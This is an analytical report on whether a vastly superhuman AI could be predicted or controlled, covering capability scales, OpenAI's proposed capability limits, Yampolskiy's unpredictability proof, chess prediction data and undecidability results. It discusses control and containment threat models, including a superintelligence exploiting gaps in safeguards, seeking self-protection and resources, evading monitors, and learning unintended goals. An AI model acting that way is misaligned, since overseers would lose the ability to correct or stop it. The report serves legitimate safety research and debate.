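# Whether a Vastly Superhuman AI Can Be Predicted or Controlled, and How Sensitive Its Philosophical Conclusions Would Be to Their Starting Assumptions

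## What the claim says and what "1000 times more intelligent" could mean

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual task. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed whether people could build one and what would follow if they did. Some of them hold that people could neither predict nor control a system with a large enough lead over them. Popular accounts often describe such a system as a thousand or a million times more intelligent than a person. The claim about prediction and control often comes with two others: that small differences in the system's starting assumptions might lead it to very different values, and that it might reason by a logic unlike the human one.

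No single author has written out the whole case. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. AI systems will come to exceed people by a very large capability gap. (A capability gap is the amount by which one agent's ability exceeds another's, on a stated measure.)
2. Across a gap that large, people cannot predict what the system will do.
3. People cannot control a system whose conduct they cannot predict.
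4. Such a system would revise its values by reasoning, and tiny differences in its starting assumptions would carry it to very different values.
5. It might also reason by a different logic, so that people could not work out its conclusions even if they knew its premises.
6. People could therefore neither control the system nor know what it would come to value.

Somebody can accept the steps about control and reject the ones about values and logic, or the reverse. Much also depends on what the terms mean. "Predict" may mean action prediction, which is foretelling the particular steps an agent will take, or outcome prediction, which is foretelling the result without knowing the steps. For example, a patient can expect a surgeon to remove an appendix without knowing where the next cut will be. Control is people's ability to determine, correct or stop what a system does. Containment is narrower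 and means keeping a system from affecting the world except through permitted channels, for instance by running it on a computer with no network connection. Alignment means making a system's aims and conduct match what the people it serves intend or value. A system can be aligned but not controlled if it does everything people want and still leaves them no power to stop it. It can also be contained but not aligned if it has terrible aims and no means of acting on them.

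### The case in public writing

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, an August 2023 essay in *Nautilus*, the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made almost all of the argument about control. They argued that an AI able to improve itself would soon be "a thousand times smarter, then a million, then a billion", and compared people who hope to control it to an ant hoping to control the result of a football game going on around it.

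In the argument behind the analogy, Hunt and Yampolskiy reasoned that people could control a superintelligence only if they could explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. They argued that nobody can explain why present systems produce the outputs they do. They also argued that nobody could predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even knowing its ultimate goals, because that would take an intelligence equal to its own (a claim Yampolskiy has elsewhere tried to prove). They concluded that without explanations or predictions there is nothing to verify, so the control problem has no solution.

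The stated grounds are weaker than this conclusion. The two authors say in general terms that human ability to explain, predict and verify AI systems is limited, but a limited ability to predict would ordinarily give limited control. To reach the stronger conclusion, they add the premise that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable at such stakes. Their version of step 3 is thus that people cannot be *sure* of controlling what they cannot fully predict. That is easier to defend than the claim that people would have no control at all, and less alarming, since people have no certainty about bridges or vaccines either.

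Hunt made the same point alone in his Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, arguing that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in a probabilistic safeguard, however small. When he put this objection to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect and that solutions are either good enough or not. Hunt's co-author Yampolskiy thought safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 percent to 2 percent, while Hunt thought one in a trillion to two in a trillion more likely. Neither man derived his figure from anything, and their estimates differ by ten orders of magnitude even though they share the same argument, which suggests that the argument doesn't determine how bad the odds are.

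Neither essay includes the steps about sensitive values and different logic. Hunt and Yampolskiy do say that a superintelligence might reprogram itself or develop its own goals, which would change its values, but they don't address the effect of small differences at the start.

Others doubt step 1. Yoshua Bengio did so in *Superintelligence*, a blog post responding to a January 2022 newspaper headline about AI "a billion times smarter than the human brain". He was confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves, because brains are machines and an artificial one could have more memory and fewer biases. But he thought it far from certain that anyone could build AI *wildly* more intelligent than people, because many computational problems run into an exponential wall. He had in mind NP-hard problems, for which every known exact method takes time that explodes as the problem grows.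 Suppose that adding one town to a delivery route doubles the work of finding the shortest route. A computer a thousand times faster could then handle about ten more towns in the same time, since ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024.

The wall is real, but people face it too, and it concerns exact answers in the worst case. A system that finds much better approximate answers could still be far ahead of people. Bengio's point is best read as a warning against assuming that a thousandfold increase in computing power produces a thousandfold increase in what the computing achieves. Someone can doubt the size of the gap and still worry about the danger. In 2023, Hunt and Yampolskiy named Bengio among the researchers whose concerns they shared.

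### Why intelligence has no agreed scale

Early definitions of superintelligence did not use numbers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The philosopher David Chalmers turned this reasoning into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010) and defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest.

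Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds so well organised that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks vastly better, in the way that a human thinks better than a chimpanzee. Multiplying by a thousand is straightforward for speed, and one can at least count the members of a collective, but it is unclear what one would multiply for quality.

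"1000 times more intelligent" is hard to interpret because "a thousand times as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as length, which has equal steps and a true zero. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that AI research lacks even an interval scale of capability, on which a unit always represents the same amount of "better". A higher benchmark score is some evidence that one model is better than another, but a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in real ability, or the opposite. Lewis pointed out that measuring how fast AI is progressing requires an interval scale. A claim that one system is "1000 times more intelligent" than another requires a scale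 that also has a true zero.

IQ can't define "1000 times more intelligent" because it measures where someone falls in a human population. Test designers set the average at 100 and, on most tests, let 15 points stand for one standard deviation. If scores followed a normal curve exactly, about one person in 77 billion would score 200 or higher, so even a comparison with every human who has ever lived could barely establish such a score. Hunt wrote in Scientific American of a machine with an IQ "of one million or more", but correctly added that a human test scale would mean nothing for such an entity, which leaves the figure of one million without a meaning.

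Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, goes further in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. In his view intelligence is not one quantity at all, and "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. He asks the reader to place a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence, and observes that zoologists have no single measure that would do it. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, and a pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic. Minds, as Kelly sees them, are bundles of many abilities, and engineers cannot maximise all of them at once, so he expects AI that differs from people in many directions and surpasses them in some. (His list of possible future minds includes one whose logic people could not understand, so he is no stranger to step 5.)

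Kelly is right about the ratio, but his conclusion is too strong. If one system does better than every person at every task that matters, it is ahead however many dimensions intelligence has, and we don't need to combine them into a single score. This report's definition of superintelligence relies on that kind of comparison. For the argument about control, a lead in just planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might be enough, even if the system were worse than people at other tasks. Kelly's remaining objection is his prediction that trade-offs will prevent any one system from leading at everything, which is an empirical question.

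Chalmers noted that his argument presupposes a property called intelligence that can be compared across systems, and he adopted this as a simplifying assumption. He also held that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent. In one of his illustrations, a machine as fast as a human takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Each successor then does the same in half the time, so the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years, though Chalmers grants that physical law would interrupt the series. After ten generations, just short of the four-year mark, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the original but 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale the 10 percent is measured.

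### A factor of 1000 on scales that exist

Speed is the easiest case because time is a ratio scale. A mind running at 1000 times human speed would do a year of thinking in 8.8 hours and a forty-year career's worth in about two weeks. While a human supervisor spent one minute deciding whether to approve a request, the machine would have the equivalent of almost seventeen hours to think about the answer.

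Humans might be able to understand each of this mind's thoughts, but the number of thoughts would make it hard to control. A supervisor reading at an ordinary pace would need 1000 hours, or twenty-five working weeks, to get through one hour of its reasoning. The need for experiments would also limit how much the mind gains from its speed. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thought alone produces progress, and points out that nobody can learn how cells age without experiments on cells. Thinking faster doesn't speed up those experiments, so a fast mind would spend much of its time waiting for them.

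Competitive games have a scale of their own, the Elo rating, which chess federations use to rank players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The odds, *E*/(1 − *E*), are then 10^(*d*/400). Since 1000 is 10³, odds of 1000 to 1 correspond to a *d* of 3 × 400 = 1,200 points, roughly the gap between the world's best chess players, rated a little above 2,800, and a decent club player at 1,600.

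The comparison is useful because the gap is familiar. The club player will lose almost every game and cannot predict which moves will beat him. Yet he can follow the champion's explanation afterwards, and no one describes the champion as a thousand times more intelligent. Elo is also an interval scale, on which only differences are meaningful, so a rating twice as high does not mean twice the ability. How decisive a lead in ability is also depends partly on how much room the contest leaves for skill, a factor missing from the ant analogy. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, however much their intelligence differs, and greater ability gives no advantage in a game of pure chance.

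For current AI, the most cited measure is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and a model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

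A thousand times 27 hours is 27,000 hours, or about thirteen years of forty-hour weeks. Reaching that would take ten doublings, or three years at 3.6 months each. This is arithmetic, not a forecast, because it assumes that the trend holds. Evaluators would have trouble noticing if it did, since nobody can time a person on a thirteen-year task. Even taken at face value, a thirteen-year horizon means that a system can finish, half the time, what one skilled person could do in thirteen years. Thirteen people might do the same in a year if the work divides well, and companies routinely manage projects of that size. A thousandfold lead on this scale would matter enormously to the economy, but it would not by itself put people in the position of the ant.

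The time horizon also measures only some abilities. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, described two tests of judgment in the same update. METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gives Kelly some support, because abilities are not all improving at the same rate. But he also wrote that he could find no evidence of AI performance growing exponentially on any measure, and the time horizon is now such evidence.

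### A proposal to limit the gap

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their reasoning, which is close to steps 1 to 3, was that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, according to a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance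 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A limit needs a scale. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which its chief scientist had recommended a week earlier: Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a measure that different developers could share. A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well it does so. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), one takes the probability that the model gave to each token in turn and computes

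log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it).

Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss, and its exponential is called perplexity. If a model has a perplexity of 8, its predictions are on average as uncertain as a guess among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Constantin quotes OpenAI as calling perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but perplexity is an odd scale for measuring how far AI exceeds people. A model with a perplexity of 8 can improve at most eightfold, to a perfect score of 1, so it could never score 1000 times better. The real limit is lower still, because no one can predict text completely. OpenAI's published curve also shows only models, with no human level for comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, remarked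 that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) includes his comment in a survey of reactions, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

OpenAI measured thirteen of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code. From these results, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, the newer rate lowers perplexity by about 14 percent a year. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold in a year. Both figures describe AI progress in 2026, so how many times better the models have become depends almost entirely on the scale used.

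Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply from 凤凰网, gives OpenAI models' scores on the index of overall capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz found the same pattern over a longer period, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together on OpenAI's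 curve despite almost three years of progress between them.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could make a model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that had changed its training objective or the way it divides text into tokens.

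The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan regards as the more likely source of misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues accepted much of this and still favoured the limit, because companies could adopt an imperfect standard and amend it later. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several and add the overall capability of the finished model, the degree to which AI speeds up AI research, and the model's ability to evade monitoring. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Both companies thus give weight to the gap between a system and whoever is monitoring it, which is narrower than the gap between human and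 machine intelligence. Evaluators can test the narrower gap directly by having a model try to get something past its monitors and counting how often it succeeds.

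## Whether a smarter agent's actions can be predicted

Step 2 of the case is that people cannot predict what a much more intelligent system will do. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof a few lines long.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
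4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even for someone who knows its ultimate goals. His proof by contradiction therefore refutes only a very strong supposition, that someone could predict every action exactly. It does not rule out a person who could foresee 999 of every 1,000 decisions, because that person would still fall short of the superintelligence. In the same paper, Yampolskiy conceded that statistical prediction can do better than random guessing, and held only that there is a limit to how well it can do. The proof doesn't establish where that limit lies. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) later acknowledged that the proof leaves room for imperfect predictions that are precise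 enough, and asked how much predictability would be sufficient.

Predicting an agent's decisions requires matching its ability only if the predictor has no help from a machine. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could predict Deep Blue's move by running the copy on the same position. They could also use the copy to play as well as Deep Blue, without getting any better at chess themselves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI and mathematics, therefore says that the designer of a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". This exception matters in practice because AI developers have copies of their systems and can run one on a test case, though this helps only if the copy behaves in the test as the original would in real use.

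The step from equal decisions to equal intelligence depends on how superhuman intelligence is defined, and Brcic and Yampolskiy noted that the proof never defines it. If intelligence includes speed, a person could reach all the same decisions as the agent a thousand times more slowly and still not be as smart. Equal intelligence does not guarantee prediction either. Two equally strong chess players often choose different moves in the same position because several moves are about equally good. Failing to predict an agent is therefore weak evidence that it is smarter.

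The proof also concerns finding a decision in advance, which can be much harder than recognising a good one. A club chess player can often confirm that a six-move combination he is shown forces checkmate, even if he would never have found it himself. A supervisor who approves or refuses a system's proposals needs to recognise good ones but may not need to be able to find them.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility" does not follow from the proof either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. All of the program's options are harmless, so the novice is safe whichever one it takes. But an AI agent with a bank account and an internet connection has many harmful options.

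### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy proposed to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi introduced in 2005 in work on detecting surprising events in video. An observer starts with a probability P(M) for each model M of what is going on, sees some data D, and revises the probabilities to P(M | D). The surprise is

S(D) = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)],

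where the sum runs over all the models. Suppose that an observer thinks a chess program equally likely to be preparing an attack or a defence, and that its next move raises the probability of an attack to 90 percent. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

Bayesian surprise is an awkward measure of unpredictability. Nobody can predict the toss of a coin known to be fair, yet its Bayesian surprise is zero, because seeing heads changes no one's beliefs about the coin. A more natural measure for predicting actions is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the observer gave to the action the agent actually took. Averaged over many tokens of text, this is the log-perplexity that OpenAI reports, apart from the base of the logarithm. An observer who thinks a player is equally likely to choose any of 30 legal moves is surprised by 4.9 bits every time.

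Yampolskiy also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent being predicted. He didn't derive this rule, but it can be roughly checked against chess records.

### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

The idea that a smarter agent's actions can't be predicted is older than the proof. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, recalled trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In 1993 Vinge extended the point from one character's actions to the whole future, including outcomes. He wrote that science-fiction writers trying to imagine a world with superhuman intelligence had run into "an opaque wall across the future".

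Yudkowsky accepted Vinge's claim about actions but rejected the rest. Under what he calls Vingean uncertainty, an observer becomes less sure of an agent's next action and more sure of the final result as the agent gets more capable. Deep Blue's programmers did not know where it would move, but they knew it would try to win and was good at winning.

To show that uncertainty about a smarter player's moves is different from ordinary ignorance, Yudkowsky imagines a second chess program. Deep Blue's opponent writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and the second program picks its move at random using those probabilities. As far as he can tell, the two programs are equally likely to make any given move, but he should expect Deep Blue to beat him and the random program to play terribly. If Deep Blue makes a move he didn't expect, he should suspect that it is better than he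 thought, whereas if the random program makes it, he can expect an early win.

An observer can predict that Deep Blue will win a chess game without predicting its moves. This can seem paradoxical, because the moves determine the result. But the observer cannot work out what the moves lead to, and knowing that Deep Blue is strong lets them predict the result without doing so. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the calculation. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who described this uncertainty as "computational inability" to see the structure of a perfectly certain environment.

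Yampolskiy quotes two replies to Vinge that take the same approach to the future as a whole. Michael Nielsen argued that predictions might become much less reliable but the laws of physics would still exclude many possibilities. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also thought one could predict much more by working out what its creators value, because it would have the power to make the world fit whatever values they gave it.

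### How often weaker players guess the move

At a gap of 1,200 Elo points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.999, so anyone who knows the two ratings can predict the result almost perfectly. How often the two players would choose the same move gives an estimate of how well the weaker player could predict the stronger one's moves.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compared the moves that chess engines and people chose in positions from online games. The engines included versions of Leela, a program that learns by playing against itself, from different stages of its training. The versions rated 1000, 1600, 2200 and 2700 chose the same move as the version rated 3200 in 28, 36, 48 and 62 percent of positions, respectively. These are Leela's internal ratings, which don't correspond to human ratings, so a 1,200-point gap may not mean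 the same thing as it would between human players. Still, all four versions matched the strongest one far more often than random choice among about 30 legal moves, which would match about 3 percent of the time.

People did about as well. Players rated around 1900 chose the same move as Stockfish, a leading chess engine, 41 percent of the time, and players rated around 1100 did so about 36 percent of the time. Both groups were looking for a good move, not trying to predict Stockfish's.

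The Leela figures loosely fit Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, since agreement falls as the gap in strength widens, but other figures from the same experiment do not. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained networks called Maia to imitate people of a particular rating. The Maia network trained only on players rated about 1100 agreed with the strongest Leela in 57 percent of positions, more than Leela's own 2200 version did. The engines were also poor at predicting people, despite being much stronger players. Stockfish never exceeded 41 percent and Leela never exceeded 46, while the Maia networks reached almost 53. Training on records of the players being predicted helped more than greater strength at chess. This comparison concerns stronger players predicting weaker ones, so it doesn't show that prediction in the other direction is easy, but it does count against treating predictive ability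 as a simple by-product of intelligence.

A predictor can guess a stronger player's moves at a high rate and still lose badly to that player. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to reproduce the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations without searching ahead. One small network picked Stockfish's best move in about 63 percent of positions. Another of the same size, trained on more games, earned a tournament rating of 2,025, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. With that gap, Stockfish would take about 98 percent of the points. Someone who guessed each move correctly with a probability of 63 percent, independently of the others, would have about a one in a hundred million chance of getting forty in a row. Yampolskiy is therefore right that nobody should expect to foresee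 a stronger agent's whole plan.

In some chess positions, the move is hard to predict because the result is certain. Ruoss and colleagues show a position in which their network could force checkmate in three moves or in five. It rated both options as certain wins and chose the slower one. When a player is far ahead, many moves win, so predicting which one the player will choose is harder and less important.

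### Why the goal has to be known

All of this assumes that the program is trying to win. An equally strong program whose designers rewarded it for losing would be very good at losing. Someone who knew its strength but not its aim couldn't predict who would win, and someone who was wrong about its aim would confidently predict the wrong winner. The more capable an agent is, the more confident we can be that it will achieve its goal, but its capability doesn't show what that goal is.

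Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may not know an AI's goal precisely, or may know it only in terms as vague as "make the world better". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop the objection in their EA Forum essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*. They agree that people can know AlphaGo's next move will bring it closer to winning without knowing what the move will be. In their view, safety requires only predicting whether a system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes. But they argue that people cannot predict this from the system's goal, however "goal" is defined.

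If a system's goal is just a summary of what it tends to do, one has to know what it will do before knowing its goal. If the goal is something the system picked up in training, developers may be mistaken about what it learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. When somebody gives it red paint outside the labyrinth, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to want red ground beneath it. They concede that writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they regard this as a fantasy for systems that learn from data.

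Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that observed behaviour alone, however much of it there is, cannot separate an agent's preferences from its way of planning. A chess player who loses every game may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Someone who sees only his moves cannot tell which without adding an assumption, for example that he is reasonably competent.

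The objection is a good one against anyone who takes the goal for granted, as Bostrom did when he assumed that the creators' values would end up in the machine. It does less damage to outcome prediction in general, because developers have evidence about a system's goals besides its behaviour, including what they rewarded in training and what they can discover about its internal workings. Knowledge of a goal can also be partial. A company may be unable to state all of its system's goals and still have good evidence that the system completes the tasks it receives and doesn't delete files without asking.

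People can predict some of an agent's actions without knowing its final goal. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment about a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. If people found superconducting cables in it, they could infer that its builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently, since power is useful for almost any purpose. By the same reasoning, one might expect a superintelligence to protect itself and gather resources. Such predictions contradict the view that people can know nothing about what a superior mind would do, though they are not reassuring.

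### Whether an agent can predict itself

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make a more ambitious argument, which would rule out a proof of safety for any sufficiently intelligent system. They claim that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will conclude before it has deliberated, that is, weighed its reasons, because a reason it hasn't yet considered might change the result. If an algorithm could predict with certainty whether a particular AI would behave safely, it would have to be simpler than the AI, and a sufficiently intelligent AI can use any procedure much simpler than itself. The AI could then run the algorithm and learn what it would conclude before deliberating. Since they hold that this is impossible, they conclude that no such algorithm exists.

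They acknowledge that they have no proof of the claim about deliberation and are relying on its plausibility. They also accept that an outsider could in principle predict someone's choice of dinner from complete knowledge of his brain. But they argue that the calculation would be longer than the deliberation, so the person himself couldn't use it as a shortcut.

The argument seems to rest on a confusion between knowing a conclusion and knowing something about it. Anyone can tell that the sum of a thousand even numbers is even without adding them up, and a programmer can prove that a sorting program will return its list in order without knowing what will be in the list. A safety algorithm would only need to establish that the AI's decision will fall within some acceptable range. An agent could know this about itself and still have to deliberate to find out which decision it will make. Kuhn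 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that it is always possible for deliberation to lead an intelligent agent outside the range. But that would be a further claim, and a doubtful one, since many people can be quite sure that no amount of reflection this evening will lead them to poison their families.

The two authors consider three ways to avoid their conclusion. First, an AI might be unable to run its own safety algorithm, but they see no way to build a general learner with such a specific gap in its abilities. Second, the algorithm might be more complex than the AI without being intelligent, but they regard this as mere stipulation. Third, the algorithm might give only probabilities. They concede that their argument fails in this case, because people routinely predict their own decisions with high probability.

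They still doubt that probabilistic prediction would be good enough, partly because of the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. As they read it, a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls, so a controller for a dangerous AI would be about as complex as the AI and perhaps as dangerous. Brcic and Yampolskiy read the theorem as applying only to the simplest of the optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without modeling how the air moves.

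### When rational agents cannot predict each other

Prediction can fail even when no agent is smarter than the others. In game theory, Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that perfectly rational players of some games cannot all learn to predict one another, whatever learning method they use.

Foster and Young use the example of matching pennies, in which players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. If the stake is a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. Neither player can then predict the other's choice, but each can predict the other's probabilities, which is all that Foster and Young require of a good prediction.

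They then replace the dollar with an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose that A studies the record and predicts that B is about to play tails. Being rational, A plays tails. But if B is also a good predictor, she expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random, and a rational player does that only when the two options are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks there is a 12.7 percent chance that A will play heads, her tastes must satisfy

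0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake),

where *u* is the value she places on each outcome. Her tastes could be any numbers within some range, while the history of the game up to that point allows only finitely many predictions. The probability that her tastes happen to balance the equation exactly is zero.

This version of the argument, which goes back to James Jordan, covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. An opponent learns to predict a player if the average of (*p* − *q*)² over all rounds so far tends to zero, where *q* is the player's true probability of some action in a given round and *p* is the opponent's forecast of it. In two-player games of pure conflict where every equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all their actions, and where a small random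 amount is added to each payoff before play begins, for almost all payoffs there is probability one that at least one player never learns to predict the other.

An earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, rational players learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is very hard to meet in games like these. Suppose each player believes the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias. Each player's best response will almost always be a definite heads or a definite tails. Neither is then tossing a coin, so both gave no probability to the strategy the other is really using.

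For the argument about superintelligence, Foster and Young's result cuts both ways. It shows that being as intelligent as an opponent isn't enough to predict it, so people could not solve the problem just by becoming smarter. But the difficulty comes from conflict, in which each side gains by doing what the other does not expect. An AI that shared people's aims would have no such reason to outguess them. (Foster and Young do extend the result beyond pure conflict. If the random additions to the payoffs follow a normal distribution, then any game has some chance of turning into one where prediction fails.)

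The theorem also concerns the players' own predictions, and Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may see clear regularities. For example, if each player in matching pennies responds to how often the other has made each move, their average behaviour approaches the equilibrium even though their individual forecasts keep failing. Most importantly, the players learn only from each other's observed actions, while developers can also read an AI's training records, run copies of it on situations they have designed, and make it submit its move before they choose theirs.

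## What the theory of computation rules out

Developers who can read an AI's code and run copies of it know far more about it than a chess player knows about an opponent. But theorems from the 1930s and 1950s show that even they cannot write a program that reads the code of any AI and always reports correctly whether it will ever do harm. Several authors have concluded from these theorems that nobody could contain a superintelligence. People accept the theorems but disagree about how much they imply for a particular AI.

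### Turing machines, halting and Rice's theorem

To prove that no program can do a certain job, we need an exact definition of a program, and Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine halts if it reaches a special halting state, and its output is whatever is then on the tape.

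A Turing machine is simple, but it can carry out any calculation that a laptop can, though far more slowly. According to the Church–Turing thesis, it can also carry out any calculation that a person could do by following definite steps. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. This includes quantum computers, which do some calculations faster. If he is right, the same limit applies to a superintelligence.

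Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. A program can therefore be the input to another program, or to itself.

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to write a single program, Halts, that takes any program P and any input x and always answers correctly whether P would eventually stop on x. Turing proved that no such program exists. If Halts did exist, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program P and runs Halts to predict what P would do with its own code as input. Contrary then goes into an endless loop if the prediction is that P would stop, and stops if the prediction is that P would run forever. When Contrary runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts predicts it will do. Halts is wrong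 in either case, so it cannot exist.

Computer scientists call this yes-or-no question undecidable because no single program can answer it correctly in every case. Many cases are still easy. For example, a program that only prints one word will clearly stop. A program that is still running after a year is harder to judge, because waiting can't show that it will never stop.

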